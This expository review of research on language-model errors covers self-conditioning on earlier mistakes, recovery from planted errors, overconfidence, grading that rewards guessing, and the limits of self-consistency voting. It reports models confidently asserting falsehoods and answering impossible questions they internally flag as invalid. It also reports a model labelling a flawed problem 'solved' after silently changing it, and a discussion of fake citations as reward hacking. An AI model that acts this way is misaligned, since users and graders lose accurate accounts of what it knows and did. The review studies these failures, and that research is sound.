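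Many of the errors came from answering before working through the problem. A transformer does a limited amount of computation before each token, and testing whether a large number is prime probably takes more than that, so the model had to guess its first word. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this habit of guessing to grading that rewards guesses over admissions of doubt. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the error rates fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Errors still snowballed within the written reasoning, and GPT-4 could recognise about 95% of the remaining false claims. In reasoning mode, models normally work through a problem before answering, so the original experiment mostly reflects older chatbots, but early steps in a long chain of reasoning can also be wrong.

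In a more controlled experiment, Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of a model's own answer by giving 22 open models pairs of questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?", and filling in the first answer for them. The two versions of each conversation differed only in whether that answer was "Yes" or "No", so any change in the second answer had to come from that word. The word did shift the second answer, in models from 0.5 billion to about 72 billion parameters. Armstrong also found a pattern in each model's activations that carried the commitment across topics, and removing it left at most 17% of the effect.

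This is strong evidence that models condition on their own answers even when nobody asks them to be consistent. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who has called chess a sport should be a little less ready to call it mainly a hobby. In-context consistency does harm only when the first answer is wrong. Wu and Xiao found that a model gives the same wrong answer in separate samples. In-context consistency can't explain this, because those samples share no earlier answer.

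### Wrong answers earlier in a long task

Snowballing concerns claims that support one wrong answer. The toy calculation predicts more broadly that mistakes will make later steps less reliable, even steps that don't depend on them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with an assigned number. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

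Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. This could have happened because long conversations are difficult, or because the models were reacting to their own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With no mistakes in the history, models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on that turn, so size largely solved the problem of long conversations. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell consistently in large and small models alike. The researchers call this effect "self-conditioning".

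The result fits the careless-author explanation, but there is another possible one. Models infer their task from examples in the prompt, so if half of the earlier totals aren't correct sums, that is evidence that the task isn't simple addition. A person who took over the job halfway through might also doubt that it was.

Small changes in accuracy matter a great deal in long tasks. If each step is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps a model can complete with probability $s$ is about

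$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, but only 13 or 14 at 95%. Self-conditioning makes this worse because the accuracy per step, $p$, falls after each mistake.

**Reasoning mode removed the effect.** With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Asking other models to write out their working didn't have this result. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards pushes models toward the right answer more than toward the most likely continuation. They also point out that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and that the Qwen3 models didn't refer to their earlier answers when they reasoned. Without those answers, a model has to add up the numbers again from the start, so it would avoid the old mistakes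 without needing to spot them.

Two further experiments support that reading. Deleting older turns from the history helped a model without reasoning mode. Telling models to check their previous total before each new step worked less well. Qwen3 hardly improved, and it sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Adding numbers is unlike most real work, so Sinha and colleagues also reviewed records of agents' failed attempts. They judged that about 48% of failures in a household simulation, 33% in online shopping and 20% on general assistant tasks resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed action might be copying its own mistake or might just be unable to find a better action.

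### Wrong drafts of the same problem

A later experiment seems to contradict the encouraging results about reasoning. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems that each came with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to judge whether each draft was correct before solving the problem. In one test, the Game of 24, the solver uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. Its results are the most useful because it had 653 puzzles, while some of the mathematics contests supplied as few as ten problems.

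| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78% | 42% | 39% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 33% | 23% |

The scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were tested only on the mathematics contests, fell much less and sometimes not at all. Correct drafts generally improved scores, so the longer prompt doesn't explain the losses.

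Cheng and colleagues tested whether the models were also copying the structure of the drafts. An answer in the Game of 24 can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each fork. The distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. The models' answers were closer to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had not.

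For example, suppose the goal is to make 24 from 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the draft answer is 3 × 5 + 4 + 6, which equals 25. Because that is so close, a solver might keep 3 × 5 and rearrange the rest. But no solution multiplies 3 by 5, so the solver has to give up the part that looked most promising. One correct answer is (3 + 5 − 4) × 6.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from models that wrongly approved the draft. To exclude those cases, Cheng and colleagues counted only attempts where the model had correctly declared the draft wrong. In the Game of 24, the new answers generally still resembled the draft, though accuracy mostly recovered. In the mathematics contests, the models differed. On the 2024 AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5% after rejecting the draft, compared with 51.9% when it had never seen one. Nemotron-32B rose from 83.8% without a draft to 93.3% after rejecting one, so it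 may have learned something from the mistake. These comparisons favor the models because they leave out every attempt where the model approved the wrong draft, which makes GPT-OSS-20B's low score striking.

The two results are largely compatible. Both teams tested Qwen3 with reasoning switched on, so the difference must lie in the tasks. In the adding task, the mistakes were in earlier turns, and the model could ignore them and work out the total afresh. Cheng and colleagues instead gave the model a complete wrong solution to the same problem. Strong models had written these drafts, so the mistakes were of a kind that a strong model is likely to accept. Removing the instruction to check the drafts didn't restore the lost accuracy, so that instruction wasn't the main cause. Reasoning mode seems to help a model ignore mistakes it doesn't need to use, but it gives weaker protection against a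 plausible wrong approach to the problem it is solving.

A third study, *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about shapes after conversations in which the model appeared to have already answered the same question wrongly. Accuracy fell by an average of 37%, and it fell even for Gemini, which could reason before answering. The effect grew as the wrong answer was repeated. In a separate test on four-option science questions, the researchers planted a random wrong option. After two repetitions, 70% of Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers matched the planted one, compared with the third expected by chance. After ten repetitions, 99% matched.

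That conversation is odd, since few people would ask the same question ten times and get the same reply without objecting. But the planted mistake was random, so the model wasn't repeating a mistake it would have made anyway.

### Recovering from a planted error

How often a mistake leads to a wrong final answer depends on how often the model catches it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it were its own. The table gives the share of correct final answers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

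| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7 billion | 88% | 11% | 59% | 18% |
| Nemo | 12 billion | 88% | 9% | 45% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 91% | 12% | 58% | 25% |
| QwQ Preview | 32 billion | 95% | 66% | 86% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 96% | 43% | 75% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 95% | 42% | 85% | 54% |
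| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 96% | 89% | 92% | 90% |

On the school problems, the three smallest models lost an average of 78 percentage points, and the next three lost an average of 45 (the paper's text gives 41.7, but the figures in its table average 45). R1 lost only 7. Larger models did better overall, but training seems to matter at least as much as size. QwQ and R1 are the two reasoning models, and QwQ recovered far more often on these problems than models twice its size. Silver and colleagues didn't compare different sizes of the same model, so they can't separate the effects of size and training.

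When a different model wrote the opening, QwQ's score on the school problems fell from 66% to 24%, whereas R1 recovered about equally well from either opening. QwQ apparently needed text in its own style to start checking itself.

A model can catch the kind of error planted in this experiment by rereading the problem. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her normal pay for overtime, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 continued for a sentence, noted that the problem gave the rate as 1.2, and corrected itself. But if the wording of a request allows the wrong reading, a model can't catch its misreading this way. Good recovery from planted errors is therefore only weak evidence that a model would recover from a misreading.

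Recovery rates also depend heavily on the method. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted one wrong step in solutions by Gemma 2 9B, and only 3.9% of its continuations on GSM8K ended in a wrong answer. A larger version of the same model got 88% wrong in the experiment by Silver and colleagues. Jia and Mu used only problems the model had already solved, but this choice explains only a small part of the gap. They mostly changed one number or operator, and the model usually continued with the correct figures without mentioning the change. The helper model used by Silver and colleagues could also rewrite a key phrase, which is probably harder to ignore.

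The comparison within the later study is more informative. The share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer rose from 3.9% on school arithmetic to 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On one of those tasks, about geometric shapes, it was 96.8%. The planted error may not have caused all of these failures, since a model that gets a hard question right once can get it wrong on a second attempt. Still, it makes sense that a model would rely more on the written steps, including the bad one, when it can't easily find the answer without them.

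A mistake at the very beginning seems to be the hardest to escape, and a model that misreads a task usually does so at the start. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted distracting text at different points in the reasoning of small models. R1-Llama-8B recovered 65.5% of the time when the text came at the start, 81.5% when it came a fifth of the way through, and 93% near the end.

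Models can also recover from a mistake without correcting it in writing. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), R1 models working on school problems reached the correct answer in 55% to 78% of cases while an error planted in their written reasoning stayed there. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. This is the reverse of a coherent error. The answer is right but the written reasoning doesn't support it, so someone grading the reasoning would reject a correct answer.

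Reasoning models recover from failures more often than ordinary models only on some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that they recovered from detected failures two to three times as often on tasks where step-by-step computation helps, but that ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading.

### What training on corrections changes

Pretraining text is mostly sound, but a model answering a question has to continue from any mistakes it makes. Zhang and colleagues thought this mismatch probably caused snowballing, and proposed training models on examples that contain a wrong solution, an admission that it was wrong, and then the right one. In the toy calculation, this would amount to adding authors who make mistakes and then fix them.

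Nam and colleagues tried a version of this in which they put wrong answers into the conversation during training and rewarded three small models for answering correctly anyway. With three wrong answers earlier in the conversation, Gemma 2 2B then answered 69.5% of a set of social reasoning questions correctly, compared with 29% after ordinary reward training. Qwen3-4B improved on social reasoning but not on logical reasoning. The training also didn't reliably help models improve their own answers over several attempts. Learning to ignore a wrong answer only restores a model's normal ability, which doesn't help with problems it couldn't already solve.

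*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts training from the openings of failed attempts, so that the model practises recovering from the kinds of mistakes models make. These openings should be closer to real use than random wrong answers.

Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. When the model was given one wrong draft, its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it scored without a draft. On three other contests, the gain was 2 to 7 points. The model also became worse at using correct drafts. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, because earlier text is usually worth relying on, and a model that relies on it less will discard some correct work along with the mistakes.

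For agents, noticing a mistake may not be enough. An agent that has booked the wrong flight has to cancel it as well as book the right one. *SecondChance* (2026) placed agents in 129 situations where something had already gone wrong, and counted how often they corrected the error and how often they recovered completely. Without help, no model recovered completely in more than 21% of runs in any test environment. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol had the best result, at 34%. A fix is impossible or unknown in 72 of the situations, so even an excellent agent would score well below 100%. But in one environment Llama 3.3 70B corrected 26% of the errors when given a plan and never recovered completely, and some smaller open models recovered more often than much larger ones.

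## Why a wrong answer sounds confident

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. None of the answers expressed doubt, yet a model that gives a different date each time can't be assigning any one date a very high probability.

When someone asks a model how sure it is of an answer, it can also output a figure, such as 90%. This figure, the answer's tone and the probability the model assigns to the answer often indicate different levels of confidence.

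Confident wording can come straight from the training text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a small test of GPT-2, an old model that was never trained on human preferences. The model gave lower probabilities to text about unfamiliar things, but phrases such as "not sure" and "perhaps" were about as rare in its answers to unfamiliar questions as to familiar ones. The paper attributes this to the style of encyclopedias, which seldom hedge.

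In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a small model had answered that Henry Feilden was an architect. Researchers replaced that answer with the right one, "politician", or with another wrong one, "priest". In tests like this, either change lowered the model's stated confidence by a similar amount. Its confidence seems to depend on whether the answer is the one it committed to, not on whether the answer is true. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) links changes in confidence to confident phrases in the model's reasoning, and finds that the length of the reasoning doesn't explain them.

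A model's stated confidence still gives some information about whether its answer is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence predicts correctness somewhat better when the model gives it after answering, especially in mathematics. The probability the model assigns to its answer can be more useful. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this probability, after a standard rescaling, predicted GPT-4o's errors and was the best predictor of whether it would decline to answer. GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when the probability was about 77%.

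### Why prediction produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead models to write falsehoods even if the training text contained none. Their proof connects writing statements to judging whether statements are true.

Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set $E$ of errors. Now set a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the statements come from the (error-free) training text and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

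$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training text each put on the statements that the model classifies as valid.

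If a model classifies a falsehood as valid, it gives that falsehood an appreciable probability and will sometimes write it. Classifying a truth as invalid can also lead to errors, because the probability that truth should have received goes to alternatives, most of which are false.

Suppose a person's birthday is missing from a model's training data, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} = 1/2$. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and $\delta$ is zero. The formula therefore gives a minimum error rate of $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

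Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared.

False answers are still avoidable. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, though it predicts ordinary text very poorly. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, but later training doesn't have to keep it there.

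### Why grading rewards guesses

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but it often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are usually scored. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that is unsure of an answer can expect a higher score if it guesses.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

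$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. With no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. With a penalty of 3, guessing pays only above 75%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
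| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Guessing pays above** | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, so its lower score before came from caution, not from knowing less.

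In a test of a simple way to reduce errors, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy (from 71% to 61% for Gemini), so a developer who cares about accuracy rankings has a reason not to use it. When each question included its scoring rule, versions of the same method raised the scores of all four models.

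Stating the penalty helped even without the consistency check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still overestimated their chances of being right. Without the check, they scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

### Objections to the incentive account

The experiment changed the models' instructions but not their training, so it shows that accuracy rankings discourage a cautious method, but not that they made these models guess in the first place. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) also notes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a reward for answering as causes, but don't separate them experimentally. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer, because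 a model can retrieve about equally little in both cases but the honest answer is different.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and abstaining, so incentives can change its style but can't stop it from making things up. This seems wrong, or at least beside the point, because "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more likely. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and whether or not that counts as choosing, it prevented a lot of false answers.

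The theory also doesn't easily explain errors in references to books and articles. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear many times in the training text, and an estimate based on facts that appear only once would predict few errors. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues reply that their formula gives only a minimum, and that neural networks may store titles poorly. This is fair, but it means even a high error rate on well-documented facts can't refute the theory.

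A bigger limitation is what the theory counts as an error. An earlier version, from 2024, defined truth only by the training text. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. The newer version separates valid statements from errors, but it leaves out misunderstandings that depend on what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The proof therefore covers invented birthdays much better than misread requests.

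### Whether models notice an impossible question

A model that answers a question with no valid answer may not have detected the problem, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tried to tell these cases apart by examining models' activations before the models wrote anything. Their impossible questions break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, and a line of Python that checks whether the number 1 starts with the character "1" causes an error, because numbers don't have that operation. Models sometimes answered "0" to the first and "True" to the second.

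Du and Hu paired impossible questions with similar answerable ones and looked for a single direction in the models' activations that separates the two groups. They tested 11 models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. On average, the direction ranked a random impossible question above a random answerable one 94% of the time. The same method separated hard questions from easy ones much less well, so the direction wasn't just detecting difficulty. The method also worked on models that had only been pretrained.

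To find out whether this signal affects behaviour, they strengthened or weakened it while four models were answering. In Mistral-7B, strengthening it raised the share of answerable questions that the model treated as invalid by 33 to 35 percentage points more than a random change did. Weakening it made the model answer impossible questions that it had previously flagged, by a margin of 38 to 44 points. Results were less even in the other models, and neither change worked in Qwen3-14B on mathematics.

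So the models had the information but often didn't act on it, which Du and Hu call a failure of routing. They compared the signal carrying this information with the direction that makes models refuse harmful requests, using a measure that is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was 0.087, which is not very surprising because models aren't trained to refuse undefined cotangents on safety grounds. The more useful comparison is with the direction that separates replies that flag the problem from replies that don't. That average was 0.40, so the signal is only partly connected to what the model writes.

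These results don't extend to every bad question. Strengthening the signal had a smaller effect when the answer was merely missing from a passage. Du and Hu also didn't study reasoning mode, and the models they tested are much smaller than the leading ones.

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 newer models 30 mechanics problems, each in a valid version and a version with one impossible detail. In one impossible version, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The other figures imply that the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the problem states that a gauge there shows it 2.84 mm lower. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve".

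The models failed on this beam in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the false reading. Claude Sonnet 5 considered whether the end lifts and took the reading as proof that it stayed down. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved".

The better models that failed typically showed the last pattern. GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 out of 90. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, and in 11 they then answered a corrected problem. Older models more often missed the flaw or misjudged it, as Sonnet 5 did on 14 of its 30 problems. AI raters sorted these replies, and no human checked the results.

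Whether Fable 5.1's reply is a mistake is debatable. An engineer who reads all of it gets a warning and a sensible answer, but software that reads only the status gets neither. The label may also be partly at fault, since "cannot solve" is an odd description of a problem the model can repair. Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" as the label and asked them to explain the defect. Rejections rose significantly in three of the four, but three of the four also solved fewer of the valid problems.

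A model can go along with a false premise, as one anecdote shows. An independent researcher told Gemini that an institute had proved that a perfect circle has four 90-degree corners. The researcher asked for the area of such a circle with radius 5, using the formula for a square, and forbade any return to ordinary geometry. Gemini answered 100, though a real circle of that size has an area of about 78.5, and invented technical terms to justify its answer. In the same conversation, it then answered correctly that a circle can't have such corners and that the institute doesn't exist.

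This example comes from a single author's session, and the prompt ruled out the correct reply, so Gemini could have treated it as a request for fiction. The session does show that a model can write a coherent falsehood about something it answers correctly a moment later. Gemini also described its earlier answer as role-play, but the researcher had offered that as one of three explanations, and a model's account of why it wrote something is weak evidence.

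### What reasoning does to confidence

Reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a problem, but it can also produce more text that supports a bad answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) asked models questions that can't be settled from the information given. The models recognised that the questions couldn't be settled 77.1% of the time when answering directly and 62.1% of the time under the instructions that asked for the most reasoning. On control questions, the same instructions changed accuracy by less than two points.

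Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked four reasoning models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to state their confidence in their answers. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. The researchers then varied how much two of the models reasoned. On hard science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 points and brought confidence closer to accuracy. On SimpleQA, where thinking longer doesn't supply a missing fact, accuracy hardly rose and confidence matched it less well.

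Error here is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning, accuracy is zero, so the gap equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. That confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from the lowest to the highest level of reasoning.

That shows confidence rising in wrong answers, but not whether it rises more than in right ones. In the title of *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that reasoning makes models more self-confident "especially when they are wrong". They compared answers given directly with answers given after reasoning. Their 2026 data record lists a later title that says "even when" instead, which claims only that confidence rises for wrong answers too.

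The weaker claim is easier to believe, since in-context consistency should make a model more confident in whatever answer its reasoning supports, right or wrong. A larger rise for wrong answers could simply reflect lower starting confidence. If confidence starts at 95% for right answers and 70% for wrong ones, it can rise by at most 5 points for right answers but by up to 30 for wrong ones.

However, there is good evidence that long reasoning helps models express their confidence more accurately. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found this in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, which tested six reasoning models on six sets of questions. In one of their examples, a model settled on the right answer early, but its confidence rose and fell as it went over the details. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* reports that on problems with several solutions, short reasoning leaves models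 too sure that they have found them all, and long reasoning reduces this overconfidence.

These findings are compatible. Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning improves calibration overall, and Mei and colleagues found the same wherever it improved accuracy. The harm appears on the questions the model still gets wrong. Smaller models may also do worse in general, since *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that training small models to reason can make them less able to recognise what they don't know.

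Training models to reason makes them express doubt more often as they reason, but *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that these expressions often don't predict whether the answer is right. Mei and colleagues instead gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and told it to look for flaws. This made o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 better calibrated but Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### Lack of understanding or a reward for answering

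A reward for answering is the better explanation when the model has some sign that something is wrong and answers anyway. This fits the invented birthdays, Du and Hu's impossible questions, and the replies in which Fable 5.1 stated the flaw. Pretraining alone can produce both the false statement and the confident tone, so the reward need not be the original cause. But later training could correct both, and grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" discourages that correction.

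Misreadings are different, because a penalty for wrong answers only discourages answers that the model doubts. Suppose a model is 95% confident that two glued tetrahedra make a triangular bipyramid. Even if a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model should answer, since it expects to gain half a point. Wu and Xiao likewise found that low confidence was a poor warning of error when a common word had a special meaning. In these cases the model has missed something or never received it, and critics who blame a lack of understanding are closer to the truth. Sonnet 5's mistake about the gauge is another example, because it looked at the decisive figure and drew the wrong conclusion.

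Training with penalties might still help a little with misreadings, by teaching a model to be less sure about the kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. That requires a grader who knows the right answer. If the grader misreads the request the same way the model does, the training will reward the misreading.

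## Whether a model's agreement with itself shows that it is right

If neither a model's tone nor its stated confidence is a safe guide, a person can ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. Developers do this on a larger scale with majority voting, which draws many answers from a model and returns the most common one. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They reasoned that there are many ways to go wrong, so mistaken lines of reasoning are less likely to end at the same answer than correct ones. If the sampled answers are $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

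$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

which is the answer $a$ with the most votes. On the school word problems of GSM8K, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model that is now long out of date, from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Majority voting can find the right answer even when a model is wrong most of the time. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over seven wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets about 10% of the votes, so with enough samples the right answer wins.

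But suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote among three samples is then right 35% of the time, and a vote among fifteen only 21%. Voting selects the answer the model gives most often, so whether it helps depends on how the wrong answers are spread.

### What disagreement proves

If a question has one right answer and a model gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't show that the model is right, because it could give the same wrong answer twice.

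Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned the first half of this into a guarantee for computer programs. Programs suit the purpose because anyone can run two of them on the same input and compare the results. For a given task, let $I$ be the probability that two programs written independently by the model give different outputs on a random input, and let $E$ be the probability that one program's output is wrong. Two outputs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the two separate chances. So

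$$I \le 2E$$

If pairs of programs disagree on 30% of inputs, the model's outputs must be wrong at least 15% of the time. Calculating this minimum doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. But when the programs never disagree, the minimum is zero, and every output could still be wrong.

Valentin and colleagues had 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus and GPT-4o, each write ten programs for every task in MBPP and HumanEval, and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task. Disagreement among the programs exposed 69% of the tasks with errors in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. Errors were less common when all ten programs agreed, but many remained. The average error in those cases was 18.7% on MBPP, compared with 30.1% over all tasks, and 4.7% on HumanEval, compared with 10.5%.

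Drawing more samples exposes more errors. With two programs per task, disagreements among GPT-4o's programs exposed 40% of the faulty MBPP tasks. This rose to 72% with ten programs and 81% with fifty. Raising the temperature also helped, but neither change can expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

The guarantee also assumes that the task has only one correct behaviour. If a request is ambiguous, like the one for the "maximum" of a mixed list, two programs can differ and both be right under different readings of it. Their disagreement is still useful because it shows that the request is unclear.

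### Wrong answers that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that voting can't correct. They call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and every further sample means the same thing as that answer. They drew 15 of these samples per question at a temperature of 0.5, and treated two answers as equivalent if an automatic test found that each implied the other.

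They counted these errors in nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. As models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of all errors. GPT-5.2's repeated wrong answers in geometry and DeepSeek's on redefined words fit this pattern.

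The number of self-consistent errors depends on the temperature, however. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 90% and its only rival 10%. At a temperature of 1, the wrong answer appears in all 15 samples about 21% of the time. At 0.5, its probability rises to 98.8%, and it appears in all 15 samples 83% of the time. So at a higher temperature, some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would not appear in every sample.

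They then tested several ways of detecting errors. One was semantic entropy, which groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. In its simplest form, if a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Ten samples split six to four have an entropy of 0.67, and ten that all agree have an entropy of 0. The table gives the AUROC of each method for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

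| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Classifier that also uses a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The fall from 0.88 to 0.46 nearly follows from the definition of entropy. An error that never varies has an entropy close to zero, so it can't look more suspect than a right answer. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples and could in principle have worked equally well on both kinds of error. They all did worse on stable errors, which are harder to distinguish from correct answers even in the model's activations.

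The last row shows the gain from adding a second model. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a classifier on the second model's activations, and combined the two classifiers' scores. They expected this to help because models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

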